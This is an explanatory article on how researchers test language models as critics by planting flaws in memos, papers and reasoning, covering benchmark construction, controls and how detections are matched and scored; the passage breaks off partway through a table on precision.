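# Does a Second Critic Catch More Flaws? Measuring Solo and Group Review by Language Models

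## What does it mean to test a critic with planted flaws?

People now use language models to review text such as computer code, scientific manuscripts, draft policies and the written reasoning of other models. A model doing this work is called a *critic*. To test a critic, researchers deliberately add errors, called *planted flaws*, to a text and record where each one is and what is wrong there. They then ask the critic to report every problem it can find. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count the flaws the critic missed as well as those it caught. They can also give the same text to several critics and see whether the group catches more than one critic alone.

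### A memo with one planted flaw

A small invented example shows the parts of such a test. The housing office of a city has drafted this memo:

> **Rent subsidy: summary for the council**
>
> 1. The subsidy pays a quarter of the monthly rent of low-income households in private housing.
> 2. A household may apply if its yearly income is no higher than 30,000.
> 3. Applications open on 1 March, and the housing office decides on each one within six weeks.
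> 4. To calculate eligibility, the office adds up the yearly incomes of all adults in the household. If the total is 35,000 or less, the household qualifies.

The original memo gave the income limit as 30,000 in both paragraph 2 and paragraph 4. A researcher changed the figure in paragraph 4 and recorded that it now contradicts paragraph 2. A family that earns 33,000 now qualifies under one paragraph but not the other.

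Three critics read the memo. The first says that the memo is clear and consistent. The second reports that the income limit is 30,000 in paragraph 2 and 35,000 in paragraph 4. The third objects that the memo sets no deadline for deciding applications, although paragraph 3 sets a six-week deadline.

Each problem that a critic reports is a *finding*, whether or not the problem exists. A *matcher*, which can be a fixed rule, a program, or another language model, then determines which findings correspond to the planted flaw. Matching is easy in the memo example. It would be harder if the second critic had written only that the income rules need another look, because that comment points to the right place without identifying the error.

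The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of planted flaws that a critic reports. It is zero for the first and third critics and 100% for the second. A single flaw allows only those two values, so a real test needs many. *Precision* is the share of a critic's findings that correspond to a real flaw. It is hard to measure when a text has flaws that the researcher didn't plant. The memo, for example, also fails to mention where the money for the subsidy will come from, and a critic that pointed this out would be right. This is a *natural flaw*, one that was in the text before the researcher changed it, so it is missing from the researcher's list. Many studies count such a finding as wrong because they have only the list to check it against. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean texts that the critic flags, so the researcher needs texts known to be clean. Even with 30,000 restored,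 the memo would serve as a clean text only for the income limit, because the funding gap would remain.

So far each critic has worked alone in a single call, which is *solo critique*. In *pooled critique*, several critics review the text without communicating, and a program or a person merges their findings. In *divided critique*, each agent (a model with an assigned task) checks only its own share, so one might check the figures and another the dates. In a *discussing group*, the critics read one another's messages before the final report, so one critic might direct another to paragraph 4 or talk it out of a correct finding.

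Suppose the council pools the three critics' findings. The merged list has two entries, the contradiction and the supposedly missing deadline. If the council previously relied on the first critic, it has gained a detection and a false complaint that somebody must look into. If it relied on the second, it has gained only the false complaint. Anyone who adds reviewers therefore needs to know whether a second critic adds detections or only more findings. The length of the merged list doesn't show this, and neither does a plain comparison between one critic and three, because a single model that gets three tries at the memo also has three chances to catch the flaw. Careful studies compare arrangements on a *matched budget*, meaning that each gets the same number of calls or of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

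### Why plant flaws at all?

Natural flaws are the ones that do damage, but critics are tested with planted flaws because nobody knows how many natural flaws a document contains. If a critic reports four natural flaws in a long policy document, an expert can check whether those four are real. But the document might have contained four flaws or forty, so the critic's detection rate can't be calculated. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes the same problem in software, where engineers usually know how many faults they have found in a program but not how many remain.

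Planting errors to get around this problem dates back to software testing in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills and compares it to how biologists count fish and other animals. A biologist can release a known number of marked fish into a lake, net a sample, and estimate the total population from the share of marked fish in the sample. An engineer can do the same with errors, which is called seeding.

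In the report's example, a program contains 80 errors, though nobody knows this, and an engineer seeds 20 more. A debugger who does not know which errors are seeded finds 25, including 6 of the 20 seeded ones, or 30%. If the natural errors were just as easy to find, the other 19 are also about 30% of the natural total, which gives an estimate of about 63 instead of the true 80. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded instead of 6, the estimate would have been exactly right, so with numbers this small, a single error can change the estimate substantially.

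A bigger worry than chance is that the calculation assumes seeded errors resemble natural ones. Engineers tend to seed small changes, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". The altered figure in the housing memo is a change of this kind. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the necessary assumptions troubling and advises against putting much confidence in the result, but says it is still better than a guess. Researchers who only want to compare two ways of reviewing need to assume less. They can give both arrangements the same planted flaws and see which catches more, even if the flaws are easier than natural ones. The comparison will mislead them only if one arrangement is especially good or bad at catching the sort of flaw that people find convenient to plant.

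The Air Force report also describes a version without seeding, which is closer to the question of whether a second critic helps. Two people debug the same program separately. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 25, with 6 on both lists. Applying the same arithmetic to the overlap gives an estimate of 83 errors in total. For someone who only wants the errors found, it matters more that the second person added 19 new ones. If the overlap had been 20, the second person would have added only 5.

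The overlap between two debuggers' findings grows when some errors are easy to find and others are hard for everyone, because both debuggers find the easy ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* points out that the overlap shrinks when the two use different techniques, because they tend to find different errors. An engineer who uses the overlap to estimate the total number of errors will guess too low in the first case and too high in the second. For an editor or manager deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer, a small overlap is better because the second reviewer then finds more of what the first missed.

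### Planted errors and human referees

Medical researchers adopted the method to test peer review, in which a journal asks outside experts to judge a manuscript. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses to it, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. To find out whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews, they assigned the reviewers at random to five groups, removed the authors' names for two groups, and asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others not to. The fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the experiment.

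The 221 reviewers who returned reports commented on an average of 2 of the 8 weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped; group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no statistically significant difference between them. Reviewers who did not know the authors' identities recommended rejection less often (the odds were about half as high, a borderline result), though they detected about as many weaknesses as the others. A reviewer's verdict is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses the reviewer found.

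A larger experiment ten years later gave similar numbers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. Between papers, some reviewers had face-to-face training, some worked through a training package on their own, and a control group had neither. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. These averages are 29% to 33% of the major errors, and training made only a slight difference. Individual results varied a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers that describes the experiment, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for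 the 2.58 average.

The matchers in this trial were two researchers who, working blind and independently, counted the planted major errors each review caught, according to the trial's main publication, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004).

On average, each referee found about a third of the errors, but not a random third, so a journal could not count on finding every error by adding referees. In all three papers, referees most often detected biased randomization, a fault in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Schroter and colleagues add that editors should be especially doubtful about errors that concern the context of a study. A second referee would often have repeated what the first reported, and both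 would probably have missed the errors that almost everyone overlooks.

Counts like these also leave out any flaws that a reviewer noticed but did not report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist recalled unknowingly reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for a *BMJ* experiment, very likely the one by Godlee and colleagues. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Researchers who test language models can instruct them to list every flaw, but they too can count only what a critic reports.

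### The first tests with language models

Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, used planted flaws to test language models as critics. Developers have since replaced the models several times, so the studies' numbers don't measure what a critic detects today, but their designs are still instructive.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries and tested whether the critiques helped people. Readers received a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many problems with the summary as they could. Some worked unaided, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt and edit. Readers with critiques reported about 50% more problems. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unaided readers.

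The researchers saw a weakness in those figures, because readers who see many suggestions may accept some bad ones. So they also used summaries with planted flaws. A person who had written an honest summary wrote a second one with a deliberate error that was hard to detect, recorded what it was, and later checked whether readers had found it. Readers with the model's critiques found more of the intended flaws, catching them 45% of the time compared with 27% for readers without critiques, with a margin of about 5 points on each figure.

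Aided readers made more valid critiques per summary than unaided readers (0.96 against 0.62), but also a modest number of extra invalid ones. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the aided readers' critiques to be valid, against 73% for unaided readers, which implies roughly 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without it. The aided readers could also reject bad suggestions. When a program merges the findings of two models, it doesn't filter out bad ones unless the designer adds a step for that.

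In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested models with no human reader in between. They wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to check the claims. One paper describes a method whose estimate of an unknown curve approaches the true curve as the data grow, then concludes that the estimate will almost certainly *equal* the true curve in the end, which does not follow. GPT-4 found the error in 7 of the 13 papers. The six papers where it failed all stated their false claim without a complete proof, so GPT-4 had no faulty step to find and would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false. Eight other models of the time, including Google's Bard, found none of the errors.

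GPT-4 also raised false alarms. In one paper, the planted flaw was a claim that certain restrictions on a list of numbers make it much faster to sort, when they make no real difference. One response missed this flaw and instead rejected the paper because it concluded that no list of more than two numbers could satisfy the restrictions. Its argument wrongly assumed that 55 is prime. A test that checked only whether GPT-4 judged the paper to be flawed would have counted this response as a success.

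The result of 7 out of 13 combines nine responses from one model. Liu and Shah used three prompts: a plain instruction, the same instruction with a worked example, and a version that fed the paper to the model a few sentences at a time. They collected three responses to each prompt and counted an error as found if any of the nine caught it. In the terms of the housing memo, this is pooled critique with one model as all nine critics. Individually, the three responses to the plain instruction caught 5, 3 and 5 of the errors. The three responses to the piecemeal prompt together caught all 7, while the other two prompts caught 5 and 6 of those same 7. Adding the other six responses to the three piecemeal ones therefore caught no new errors and raised the number of papers with a false alarm from one to two, though thirteen papers are too few to generalise from.

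## How are flaws planted in reasoning and policy text?

Liu and Shah wrote their 13 short papers by hand. This gave them full control over each error, but 13 papers are too few to tell apart two critics of similar ability. Later researchers have built larger sets in four main ways. A program can write the document and the flaw together, a model can rewrite part of a real paper, a person and a model can work through a list of error types, or experts can write and label flawed solutions. The methods differ in how certain the researcher can be that a flaw is real and in what a critic has to do to find it.

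### A program writes the document

Labels are most certain when the researcher controls the whole text. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026, not the Liu who co-wrote *ReviewerGPT?*) tested how well models check credit memos, in which a lender assesses an applicant, against six written requirements. A program wrote all 300 memos without a language model. It based each one on a record from a public dataset of credit card customers, which includes details such as the credit limit, the customer's age and six months of repayments. The dataset has no incomes or jobs, so the program drew those from fixed ranges and put them into template sentences. Each memo has about 1,100 words.

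One requirement is that every income figure used in the affordability calculation must match the monthly income in the employment section. Liu planted three kinds of defect. A *bare* defect is a plain conflict between two statements. For example, one memo gives a monthly income of 23,200 Taiwan dollars and later computes a ratio from 46,900. A *masked* defect includes an explanation for the conflict. Another memo gives an income of 37,000, then states that the lender ran its test on 31,700 because it left out 5,300 of irregular overtime. The subtraction is correct and the explanation is plausible, but the mismatch still violates the requirement. An *arithmetic* defect is a sum or ratio that the memo works out wrongly.

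Each defect changes one sentence. Liu counts each requirement on each memo as one case, which gives 1,800 cases. Of these, 1,136 are clean and 664 (37%) contain a defect.

Three sources had to agree on every label. The generating program set it, a second program recomputed it from the finished text, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model larger than any that Liu tested, read the memo without seeing either label. On the first pass, the model's judgment differed in five cases. In four, it identified a wrong figure but expressed doubt about whether the requirement covered that sentence, or about what the figure referred to. In the fifth, it found no error. Liu reworded two requirements and regenerated the memos with one sentence changed, after which all three sources agreed on every case. A careful reader can dispute whether a flaw breaks the rule as written, even when a program writes both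 the text and the flaw.

This certainty limits the variety of defects. Every defect in the memos is an internal inconsistency that a program can verify, so none is an omission, a mistake about the outside world or a matter of judgement.

### A model rewrites a real paper

Real papers contain arguments that are hard to produce from templates, and a language model can damage those arguments in large numbers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. They chose accepted papers because reviewers had already checked them, and recent ones because models were less likely to have seen the originals in training. Their procedure runs as follows:

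1. A model reads the paper and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, the model changes one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and explains what it broke. The error must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
3. A fresh copy of the same model discards invalid errors, such as a passage that openly announces a mistake or one that only points out a limitation the paper already has.
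4. A fresh copy discards errors that it judges too easy.
5. A program looks for the original passage in the paper and replaces it. It drops the error if nothing in the paper closely matches the passage the model claimed to be changing.
6. The model lists any other passages that the error affects, so that a critic can get credit for pointing to those too.
7. The researchers give a fresh copy the altered paper, tell it that a claim in the paper is broken, and ask it to find the error. If it succeeds, they discard the error.

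Xi and colleagues ran the whole procedure with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and again with OpenAI's GPT 5. Most of the errors did not survive:

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model discarded easy ones | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching to the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After the model searched for them itself | 1,560 | 632 |
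| In papers that still compiled as PDFs | 1,287 | 468 |

The researchers then kept one error per paper, which left 448 papers altered by Gemini and 265 altered by GPT 5, for a total of 713 test items.

GPT 5 rejected about four in five of its own planted errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected about one in six. Each model judged only its own work, so these counts don't show whether GPT 5 wrote easier errors or applied a stricter standard.

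Filtering for difficulty also changes what a detection rate means. The model that wrote each error in the final set failed to find it in a single search. This selection partly explains a low detection rate, and it probably lowers the rate most for the model that did the filtering. Some errors also survive by luck. Xi and colleagues note that repeating the search would have removed a few more, but they ran it only once because of the cost.

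In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) choose more deliberately where to plant a flaw. Their model maps which results support which conclusions, and which conclusions support the paper's findings, then breaks one of these links. It can rewrite a correlation as a cause, reverse cause and effect, or remove the conditions under which a finding holds. It can also add a result that the experiments never produced. For example, it might add a claim of a 7% gain to a paper that reports a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of maths problems. Or it can weaken a result until the conclusion no longer follows, for instance by lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. The model then edits the rest of the text to match, so that the paper still reads coherently.

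### Working from a list of error types

A model that chooses its own errors may favour a few easy kinds. In early trials for *FLAWS*, models sometimes produced only superficial or stylistic mistakes. A list of error types makes the errors more varied. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Claude on a benchmark for experimental psychology. The benchmark began with a taxonomy of 62 error types drawn from existing checklists, including statistical mistakes, faulty causal inference and measures that don't capture what they are meant to. Litvak then planted 100 errors, ten in each of 10 open-access papers.

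The errors in the first set were so basic that models found them right away, which made the set useless as a test. To make it harder, Litvak deleted text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation required for a paper's meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier studies). Another removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. A careful reviewer should notice these gaps and ask for the missing information.

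It is harder to show that a deletion is a flaw, because the remaining text can look like an honest paper that never had the missing sentence, while an altered figure usually conflicts with something else on the page. Litvak removed from one paper the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Many published papers have no such statement, so whether its absence is an error depends on the reviewer's standard. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not check all 100 by hand, and accepts that a few may be wrong.

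Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors concern citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues, and each type has subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error changes a constant from 360 to 370 in one place but leaves it at 360 in the rest of the paper. A clear one changes a computation's new running time from 4 minutes to 6, while the paper still says that it used to take 13 hours and is now about 200 times faster. A blatant one changes 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract.

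The researchers spread the twelve combinations of type and severity over three copies of each paper, so no copy has more than four planted errors. Grading the errors by severity lets them see how detection changes as errors become more obvious. They warn that the grades are comparable only within a type, because a subtle numerical error may be easier to find than a subtle citation error.

Some of the subtle errors are barely errors. In one astrophysics paper, the edit deletes "Schechter-like", a term for the shape of a curve, from the description of a model taken from earlier work. The new sentence is vaguer but still true, and a critic that doesn't object to it is counted as having missed an error.

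### One wrong step in a chain of reasoning

When an argument proceeds step by step, a change to one step affects the steps that depend on it. Suppose a model explains why a household qualifies for the rent subsidy in the housing memo:

> 1. The two adults earn 14,000 and 13,000 a year.
> 2. Together they earn 27,000.
> 3. That is 3,000 below the limit of 30,000.
> 4. The household qualifies.

A researcher changes the total in step 2 to 37,000. If the later steps stay the same, step 3 no longer follows from step 2, and a critic can notice the mismatch without adding up the incomes. The researcher can also carry the error forward, so that the total is 7,000 above the limit in step 3 and the household does not qualify in step 4. The later steps then follow from step 2, so the critic has to check the addition to find the error.

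Carrying the error forward makes the test stricter but complicates the labels. The new step 4 reaches a false conclusion by sound logic, so two experts might disagree on whether to mark it as wrong. They should still agree that the reasoning first goes wrong at step 2, so labelling only the first wrong step avoids the dispute.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) labels flaws this way in two of its five datasets. For one, the researchers took 187 questions in mathematics, physics and other technical subjects for which experts had written detailed solutions. They numbered each sentence as a step, then asked a version of GPT-4 to corrupt the solution and report the error, its location and the wrong answer it led to. They reviewed every result by hand and kept 95 questions, dropping those where, for example, the original solution contained mistakes or the model had not introduced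 a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the corrupted solution still arrived at the right answer, so a critic that checked only the answer would miss the error.

The other dataset uses 191 difficult science questions. GPT-4 drafted solutions that argue for a wrong answer, and experts, most of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, tried to make the errors subtler. They revised 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged. The researchers then set aside seven questions as unreliable. Recchia and colleagues told the experts that a flawed solution should be able to fool a non-expert with access to the internet and a calculator. They also asked for a clear first error whose location other experts would agree on.

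Flaws in computer code are much easier to confirm. For another of the datasets, GPT-4 introduced a subtle bug into working programs, and the researchers ran each program on existing test cases to make sure it now failed. They then selected 325 that GPT-4 itself had not recognised as flawed, the same kind of difficulty filter that Xi and colleagues used.

*SciReview*, a benchmark built on research texts by experts, has a specialist plant a few errors in each text and explain each one in writing. Its rules exclude errors that a reader could settle by looking something up, and edits that make the text incoherent. The researchers sort the errors into two levels of difficulty by trying them on several leading models. Using several models makes the test depend less on any one model's weaknesses, though such a filter still favours errors that current models miss.

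Researchers who plant flaws in whole documents must also choose whether to carry an error forward or leave the rest of the text alone. Liu changes one sentence and leaves the others, as do Zubeldia and colleagues in many of their edits, so a critic can find these flaws by comparing passages. *FLAWS*, *SciReview* and the edits by Dycke and Gurevych are meant to produce text that is coherent but wrong, so the critic has to judge whether the argument holds. A critic's detection rate on one kind of flaw therefore does little to predict its rate on the other.

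### Five flaws in the housing memo

None of these studies plants flaws in a law, a contract or a proposal for public policy. The housing memo can show what such a test would involve. Suppose that the clean version, with an income limit of 30,000 in both paragraph 2 and paragraph 4, continues as follows:

> 5. The office expects to pay 2,000 households an average of 250 a month, a total of 6 million a year.
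> 6. During a one-year pilot in one district, evictions there fell by a fifth. They fell by about as much in the rest of the city, so the pilot does not show that the subsidy prevents evictions.
> 7. Applicants prove their income with payslips for the past twelve months. Pensioners may send a pension statement instead.
> 8. The subsidy exists to keep families in their homes when rents rise. If a landlord raises the rent, the subsidy rises too.

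A researcher could plant five different flaws in it:

| Flaw | Edit | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Paragraph 4 gives the income limit as 35,000 | A program |
| Arithmetic error | Paragraph 5 gives the total as 5 million | A program |
| Unsupported causal claim | Paragraph 6 concludes that the pilot shows the subsidy prevents evictions | Judgement |
| Missing exception | Paragraph 7 no longer mentions pensioners | Judgement |
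| Rule that defeats its aim | Paragraph 8 says that the subsidy ends if the landlord raises the rent | Judgement |

A program can compare the two income limits and multiply 2,000 by 250 by 12. It has to match the figures that belong together, which is simple in a memo built from templates and harder in one that a person wrote. The researcher could also use Liu's method to mask the contradiction, by explaining in paragraph 4 that 35,000 is the usual limit plus a 5,000 allowance for two earners. The program would still detect two different limits, but a critic might accept the explanation.

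Dycke and Gurevych's model could introduce the causal claim, since that edit turns a correlation into a cause. To confirm the flaw, a reader has to understand why the figures for the rest of the city matter.

A program can verify that the sentence about the exception for pensioners is gone, but it can't determine whether leaving it out is a flaw, since the city may want to subsidise only people in work. The researcher can make the case clearer by leaving evidence elsewhere in the memo, such as a budget line for pensioner households. The omission then conflicts with that evidence, but it also becomes easier to find.

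The flaw in paragraph 8's rule is the one a program would be least able to detect. The figures are correct and the wording is clear, so a reader can find the flaw only by working out what would happen to a family whose rent goes up. Even then, someone might defend the rule as a way to discourage landlords from raising rents. Several people should therefore label such a flaw independently, and the researcher should expect some disagreement.

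Experts can disagree about whether legal reasoning is flawed. For part of *FindTheFlaws*, three attorneys reviewed each model-written argument about contract or evidence law and marked the sentences they considered flawed. Of the 522 sentences, 103 were marked by exactly one attorney. Recchia and colleagues labelled these sentences ambiguous and left them out of the evaluation, according to the 2026 version of their paper. Those flaws were natural rather than planted, but researchers who plant flaws in policy text will face similar disagreements. If they keep only the undisputed cases, their test will leave out many of the questions that policy reviewers argue about.

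Liu's credit memos are the closest of these test sets to a policy document, because the critic must apply written rules to a text. Two other studies of rules and policies rely on flaws that were already in the text. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked models to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. Two of the researchers checked the reported contradictions by hand, but they could not calculate a detection rate because they had no complete list of the contradictions in the policies.

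*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) used a list of 13 known exceptions to a bank's lending policy, spread over 11 real loan applications. The policy may permit such an exception, but staff must document it. The list was incomplete, as the model also found exceptions that nobody had marked. In another case, the model called an application compliant because staff had already disclosed the listed exception. The evaluation counted this as a miss, although the model had correctly identified both the exception and its disclosure.

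### Controls

Suppose a critic reads the altered memo and objects to the pilot in paragraph 6. The planted claim may have prompted the objection, or the critic may object to every pilot it sees. The researcher can find out by giving the same critic the memo without the planted flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues include an unaltered copy of every paper for this purpose. Real papers have natural flaws, so the researchers also check whether complaints about the unaltered copy are justified. Liu has less need for this check because the program makes the clean cases correct from the start. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

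Dycke and Gurevych pair flawed papers with copies that contain harmless edits instead. They change active sentences to passive or the reverse, switch between American and British spelling, introduce small language mistakes, or move tables and captions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of automated reviewing, counts 391 damaging edits and 540 harmless ones across 133 papers. If a critic's reviews change as much after harmless edits as after damaging ones, the changes are not evidence that it noticed the flaw.

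Researchers also need to check that the flaw is real. For *FLAWS*, people accepted 53 of the 59 errors they examined from Gemini and 57 of the 59 from GPT 5. The rest only restated an assumption, simplification or limitation already in the paper. If the same shares hold for the full set, about 55 of its 713 errors are not real, and a critic that rightly ignores them loses points. An automatic check can't replace this review. The program that Zubeldia and colleagues use confirms that an edit changes the intended passage, leaves the citations intact and doesn't stop the paper from compiling, but not that the new text is wrong.

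A critic might also single out an edited sentence by its style, without understanding what is wrong with it, for example if the sentence says "family unit" where the rest of the memo says "household". The people who checked the *FLAWS* errors found no such surface inconsistencies, but a model may pick up patterns that people overlook. The harmless edits help here too, because a model writes some of them, so model-written wording alone doesn't distinguish a damaged paper from a sound one.

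The last control is a record of which model wrote each flaw, since a model may be unusually good or bad at finding its own. Xi and colleagues ran both their inserting models on the same 623 papers, so they can separate the results by the model that wrote the flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the machine learning papers. If a critic does better in one field, the cause could be the field or the model that wrote the errors. Litvak built the psychology set with Claude and then tested several versions of Claude on it, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether Claude's involvement raised or lowered them.

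## How is a detection scored?

Suppose two more critics read the housing memo in which paragraph 4 gives the income limit as 35,000 instead of 30,000. One writes, "Paragraph 4 should explain who counts as an adult in the household," which points to the right paragraph but misses the flaw. The other writes, "The memo has two different ceilings for earnings," which identifies the flaw without saying where it is. A person can immediately tell which critic found the flaw, but a program that sorts thousands of findings needs a rule, and a simple rule could easily credit the wrong comment.

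### Matching findings to planted flaws

A matcher can compare where a finding points, which words it uses, or what it means. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, relies mainly on place and wording. Song had models review 30 Korean texts (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A program then compared every finding with every planted error in the same text and awarded points:

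- 3 points if the finding gives the same line number as the error, or 1 point if it gives a line within five lines of it
- up to 4 points for wording, depending on how many of the keywords in the record of the error also appear in the finding
- 1 point if the critic assigned the finding to the right type of error, such as a factual error or an internal contradiction

A finding needs two points to count as a detection. The right line number is enough by itself, as Song acknowledges. A nearby line with the right error type is also enough, even if the finding shares no keyword with the record. The comment about adults would therefore count if it gave the right line number. The comment about ceilings gives no line, so even with the right error type it would need to match a quarter of the keywords. It says "ceilings" and "earnings" where the record probably says "limit" and "income". Song did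 not check the matches by hand.

Keyword matching also makes the score depend on the language of the review. Song recorded the planted errors in Korean, but in one round 20 of the baseline critic's 30 reviews were in English, while the other critics wrote mostly in Korean. A finding written in English can contain few of the Korean keywords, so the baseline's score may be too low.

An earlier paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), shows how much the matcher can affect scores. Song revised it to strip Korean word endings before comparing keywords and to accept near matches between phrases. On the same 30 texts, the baseline's F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision, rose from 0.286 to 0.376. The higher figure comes from new reviews with a new prompt, but Song attributes the rise to the matcher because rescoring the original reviews gave similar values. By comparison,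 the best critic in *When Does a Second Model Help?* beat the baseline by only 0.037, so scores from two studies with different matchers are hard to compare. Rankings within a study can be more stable. When Song tried several point thresholds with the revised matcher, the order of the arrangements stayed the same.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers and counted an error as detected only if a review comment matched it in both place and meaning. Every comment in the reviews they scored quotes the passage it concerns. A program first checks whether the quotation and the altered passage overlap enough, by default meaning that one covers at least 75% of the other. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation identifies the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a detection. The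 comment about adults could pass the first stage but should fail the second.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the required overlap on 58 errors in mathematics papers. At 75%, 138 pairs of a comment and an error reached the judge, and 25 of the errors counted as detected. At 50%, 377 pairs reached the judge, but only two more errors counted. They conclude that the looser setting mostly lets in comments that are close to an error but don't identify it. A matcher that checked only location would have credited those comments. This check varied only the first stage, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on the judge or on the cutoff of 3.

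For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues are more lenient and accept either kind of evidence. Each critic returns excerpts that it flags as containing an error. A program counts the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an excerpt into the recorded passage, and gives credit if the two are similar enough. The critic also gets credit if a model judge decides that they match. Since a critic could get credit by quoting the whole paper, the researchers allow at most ten excerpts and limit their length.

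The paper also compares the matcher with two human annotators, who independently judged whether a critic had found the planted error in each of 285 cases. They disagreed in 32 cases, or 11%. In the 253 cases where they agreed, the matcher credited about 62 of the 63 detections they had accepted and about six they had rejected, so it is accurate but slightly overcounts detections. The annotators' disagreements show that human matching, the usual standard for checking a program, also produces errors.

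### Why a verdict is weaker evidence than a named flaw

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking only whether the text contains a mistake. But a critic can give the right answer for the wrong reason, as GPT-4 did when it rejected a flawed paper on the grounds that 55 is prime. Under this scoring, a critic that rejects every text is credited with detecting all the flaws, and one that tosses a coin with about half, though neither could identify and locate many of them by luck.

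In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked how often models that correctly rejected a recommendation also gave the correct reason. Five models audited an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as price, food and service. Each flawed recommendation violated exactly one criterion, and one of the customer reviews shown to the model revealed the violation. The models rejected more than 99% of these recommendations.

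That figure alone proves little, because one of the models also rejected at least 58% of the correct recommendations. The researchers therefore recorded whether each rejection named the criterion that the restaurant violated, which they call a right-reason hit. Right-reason hits made up 98% of the rejections of flawed recommendations. A critic guessing among three criteria would be right about a third of the time, so the models had clearly found the errors. The task was still easier than an open review, because the models had a list of criteria to check.

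Liu's scoring of credit memos falls somewhere in between. The critic gives a verdict on each of six requirements and quotes a sentence as evidence, but a "fail" verdict on a violated requirement counts as a detection whatever sentence the critic quotes. This rule can also count a real discovery as a false alarm. When three agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 divided the requirements among themselves, they raised 28 false alarms. In 17 of these, the agent quoted a sentence that was defective, but under a different requirement. Only one of the single agent's 15 false alarms was of this kind. Liu found these cases by matching text and checked twelve flags by hand, so the counts are approximate. Scoring by verdict alone probably made the divided review look worse than it was.

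### Findings that match nothing

A finding that matches no planted flaw may still be correct, like a complaint about the housing memo's missing source of funds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song counts every unmatched finding as a false positive but notes that some may be real defects. This penalises a critic for finding natural flaws. Limiting how many findings a critic can report can make the problem worse. In *FLAWS*, a critic that correctly reports a natural error uses up one of its ten excerpts.

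Nguyen and colleagues don't report precision for their planted-error test because, they say, only experts could tell which unmatched comments describe real problems. Their indirect evidence comes from a public website where people uploaded papers for automated review and could vote on each comment. A language model sorted the 283 comments that users disliked by the likely reason. It classified 109 as false positives but 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed, so an author's rejection doesn't prove a comment wrong. The researchers checked 26 of these classifications and agreed with 23, though they regard the share of correct comments as an upper bound.

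Researchers have two ways to measure precision properly. They can write text that has no natural flaws of the kind under test, as Liu did, or have experts judge the unmatched findings. The expert method works on real documents, but it takes more work with each critic added to the group.

Duplicates raise a different problem. A critic may describe the same flaw twice in different words, and separate critics will often report the same one. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song treats a repeated detection as a finding that earns no credit, so it lowers precision. The average counts per text show how much depends on this choice. One review produced 9.3 findings: 2.64 detected a planted error, 1.43 repeated such a detection, and 5.23 matched nothing. When the same model reviewed each text a second time in a fresh session, the combined total was 18.4 findings, of which 3.10 were detections, 5.60 were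 repeats and 9.70 matched nothing. These averages give three different versions of precision:

| Treatment of repeated detections | One review | Two separate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 28% | 17% |
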